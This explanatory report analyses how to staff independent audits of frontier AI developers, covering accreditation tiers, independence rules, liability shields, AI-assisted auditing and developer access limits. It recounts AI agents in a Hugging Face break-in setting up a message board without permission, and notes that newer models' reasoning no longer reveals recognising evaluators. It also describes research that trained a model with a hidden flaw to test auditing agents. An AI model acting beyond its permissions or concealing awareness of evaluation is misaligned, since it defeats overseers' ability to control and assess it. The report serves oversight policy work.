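### Starting before there are enough auditors

Supporters of audits argue that waiting for a complete profession would take too long. Like Miles Brundage, Nat Purser works at AVERI, a non-profit that designs audit standards. Purser, who directs its American policy, told Irwin that continual auditing is "a really intensive ask" but probably not an insurmountable one, given a strong and coordinated effort.

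Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are writing a federal bill that would use independent verification organisations but let the government do part of the work until there were enough of them. They had not released a text by mid-November. Unlike a postponement, the plan would let auditors begin learning from real cases while the private organisations were still growing. Congress would also not have to choose between delaying the whole law and accepting audits from anyone who applied.

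However, the government would have to hire from the same pool. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of the relevant skills, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one". If the government hired 20 evaluators from the non-profits, the country would have no more evaluators than before. The plan would add evaluators only if the government retrained its own scientists and security staff or attracted people who now work for developers.

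Accounting firms and penetration testers could take over checks of governance and computer security from the government early, because they already do similar work. The government could keep the tests that need secret information or unusual access, and train private evaluators alongside its own. Congress would need to set a date for each handover, or audit firms would have little reason to hire. The number of defence cybersecurity assessors grew after the Pentagon's final rule, which suggests that firms respond to a credible timetable. The later suspension might make them doubt future timetables.

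A gradual start could also use the easier assurance levels first. If four leading developers had level 2 assessments and the other four had level 1 assessments by five people over two months, the Massachusetts schedule would need 76 staff instead of 114. But level 1 assessments cannot detect dangerous abilities that take skill to bring out, or companies that hide information. The compromise is reasonable only if the four companies with level 1 assessments are behind, and a single breakthrough could make one of them a leader before its next audit.

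### Stretching a small pool of experts

Tiered accreditation would help match experts to the work. At level 1, a single evaluation organisation or small team can do the assessment. Level 2 requires an accredited lead auditor, with subcontractors for subjects such as biosafety, and level 3 requires several accredited auditors. Less experienced organisations could start at level 1, which would leave the most experienced people free for harder cases. Brundage and colleagues also want an independent body to supervise the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, and that body would need staff who could recognise a bad audit.

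Teams that mix accountants with AI evaluators save the most specialist time. Desai points out that a technical or assurance background does not automatically qualify someone to assess every part of an AI system. Accountants could check the company's records and who approved the release, leaving evaluators free to judge the tests. One lead auditor would have to combine the findings, because a weakness in the controls might matter only because of what the model can do.

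The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and the AI Underwriting Company already have a commercial version of such a combination. They have paired an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Their work addresses a much narrower question than the safety of a frontier developer, but it could teach accountants and technical testers to work together.

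Academics could add expertise, but those who audit part-time may spend most of their hours keeping up with evaluation methods. A professor who audits one day a week provides about nine weeks of work a year. If keeping up takes eight of those weeks, only about one remains for the audit. Hiring academics makes sense when their own research already keeps them current, or when they can take a full term away from teaching to join one assessment. It also makes sense for rare specialists, such as biologists, whom a team may need for only a few days.

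Independence rules can make evaluators harder to recruit. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, includes an employment check. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator hoping to join a company next month has a reason to please it, so disclosing job offers seems worthwhile even if it deters some people.

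Stricter conflict-of-interest rules could still leave enough evaluators. Suppose there are 34 evaluators and each has a conflict with two of the eight developers. If the conflicts are evenly spread, each developer still has about 25 eligible evaluators. Shortages arise if most of the conflicts involve the same one or two developers, which is likely if those developers have trained many of the evaluators.

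Independence rules for audit firms may be harder to satisfy. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10 or 15% of a firm's annual fees can threaten its independence. A firm whose only clients were the eight frontier developers, all paying the same amount, would get 12.5% of its fees from each and would need other clients to meet a 10% limit. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher limit. They also want alternatives to developers paying their own auditors, which would address the dependence more directly.

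Legal protection could bring in qualified people who are afraid of being sued. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, rules that shield auditors and safety researchers from certain legal claims if they act in good faith and follow established practice. Such protection could matter when a test involves getting round a model's safeguards or handling information about weapons. The whistleblower section of the Illinois law protects employees who report safety dangers but does not mention outside auditors.

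The liability shield should not cover careless work. An accounting firm that signs a bad audit can face large claims, which is one reason it checks junior staff's work carefully. If AI auditors faced no such risk, a firm could take on more clients than it could properly examine. Protecting only auditors who follow good practice avoids this, but is difficult while good practice is unsettled. Illinois requires its auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, yet Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of frontier AI.

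### How much of an audit AI can do

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in showed why auditors need AI. The agents that took part left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They had also left about 1.2 million file fragments on a message board they had set up without permission. METR's small team used AI to analyse this material, as Hall and Thompson (2026) recount in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*

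Even if every transcript were only a million tokens long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours for each and 65,000 hours for all of them, or roughly 36 years of working time. With AI, METR finished in weeks an investigation that no realistic number of trained people could have done.

METR could not fully trust the results, however, and its report described the agents it used as often unreliable. Checking the results is also slow. Suppose an AI tool judges 1,200 transcripts harmless, and people spend 3,000 hours reading a random 60 of them without finding a mistake. The tool could still have misjudged about 5% of the 1,200, because a sample of 60 would miss an error rate that high about one time in twenty.

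Reviewing random samples of a model's interactions also does not help people to anticipate new problems, Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised who was talking to them, but newer models' reasoning does not, and an AI tool that reads transcripts can't report a motive that the transcripts do not show.

A 2025 Anthropic experiment, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, tested reliability more directly. Researchers trained a model to have a hidden flaw and set an AI agent to find it. The agent succeeded in about 13% of its attempts, rising to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations. Models have improved much since then, so these figures probably understate what AI can do now. They still suggest that running many investigations and letting people examine the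 leads is sensible.

AI saves staff only if checking its work takes less time than doing it. If AI takes over a share *a* of the work and people spend a fraction *v* of the original time checking that share, the number of staff becomes

$$S_{\text{new}} = S\,[(1-a) + a\,v]$$

If AI does half the work and checking its output takes a fifth of the time that half originally took, the 114 staff in the example would fall to about 69. If checking takes four-fifths of the time, the number would fall only to 103. Even with perfect AI tools, 57 people would still have to do the other half of the work, such as interviewing staff and deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

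The first tasks to automate are those whose answers people can easily verify. An AI tool can find every log entry that contradicts a company's account, and an auditor can then check each one. A conclusion that nothing is wrong is harder to verify. AI may also increase the amount of evidence auditors are expected to examine, as it did in the Hugging Face case. Audits would then become more thorough but need just as many staff.

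An audit firm could keep giving trainees practice by having them review a few cases before they see the AI's answers, and then compare those with their own. This uses time that would have been spent on checking anyway, and it lets the firm measure how reliable both the trainees and the AI are.

### When access runs out before people do

METR's investigation also depended on computing power that OpenAI controlled. The team repeatedly asked OpenAI to raise the limit on how much text it could process, from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and finally 400 million. A job that took three days at the final limit would have taken thirty at the first, even with ten more investigators.

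The analysis used about $400,000 worth of AI, according to Hall and Thompson. That is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire level 1 audit. If all 32 assessments under the Massachusetts schedule needed as much, the bill would be almost $13 million a year. This is affordable compared with $57 million for staff, but an audit firm paid a fixed fee might be tempted to search less of the evidence. Relying on the audited company's own AI could also make the audit less independent, since the company could limit or change the tool during the audit.

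If auditors spend only 50% of their time on assessments instead of 70%, because documents arrive late or developers don't answer their questions, the number of auditors needed rises from 114 to 160. Recruiting and training the extra 46 would take far longer than making developers reply promptly.

Illinois gives auditors access to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. It also lets developers restrict note-taking and copying, and require auditors to read documents on the company's premises. These restrictions can protect valuable secrets, but they can also let a developer make an audit very slow without breaking the law. They make it harder to use academics in other cities or to have a second expert check a conclusion.

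Brundage and colleagues suggest secure rooms and monitored computers, along with a fast way to settle disputes over access. They also suggest that if a company withholds evidence without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst, as financial auditors sometimes do. The company then has a reason to cooperate, and the auditor doesn't have to prove what the missing evidence contains.

An audit law could go further by setting minimum usage limits and deadlines for answering questions, and by requiring interviews with the staff who built the model. It could also pause the licensing deadline while a developer withheld evidence, so that the delay would postpone the licensing decision instead of shortening the review. An agency could enforce most of these rules with lawyers and administrators, who are much easier to find than people who can test a frontier model.
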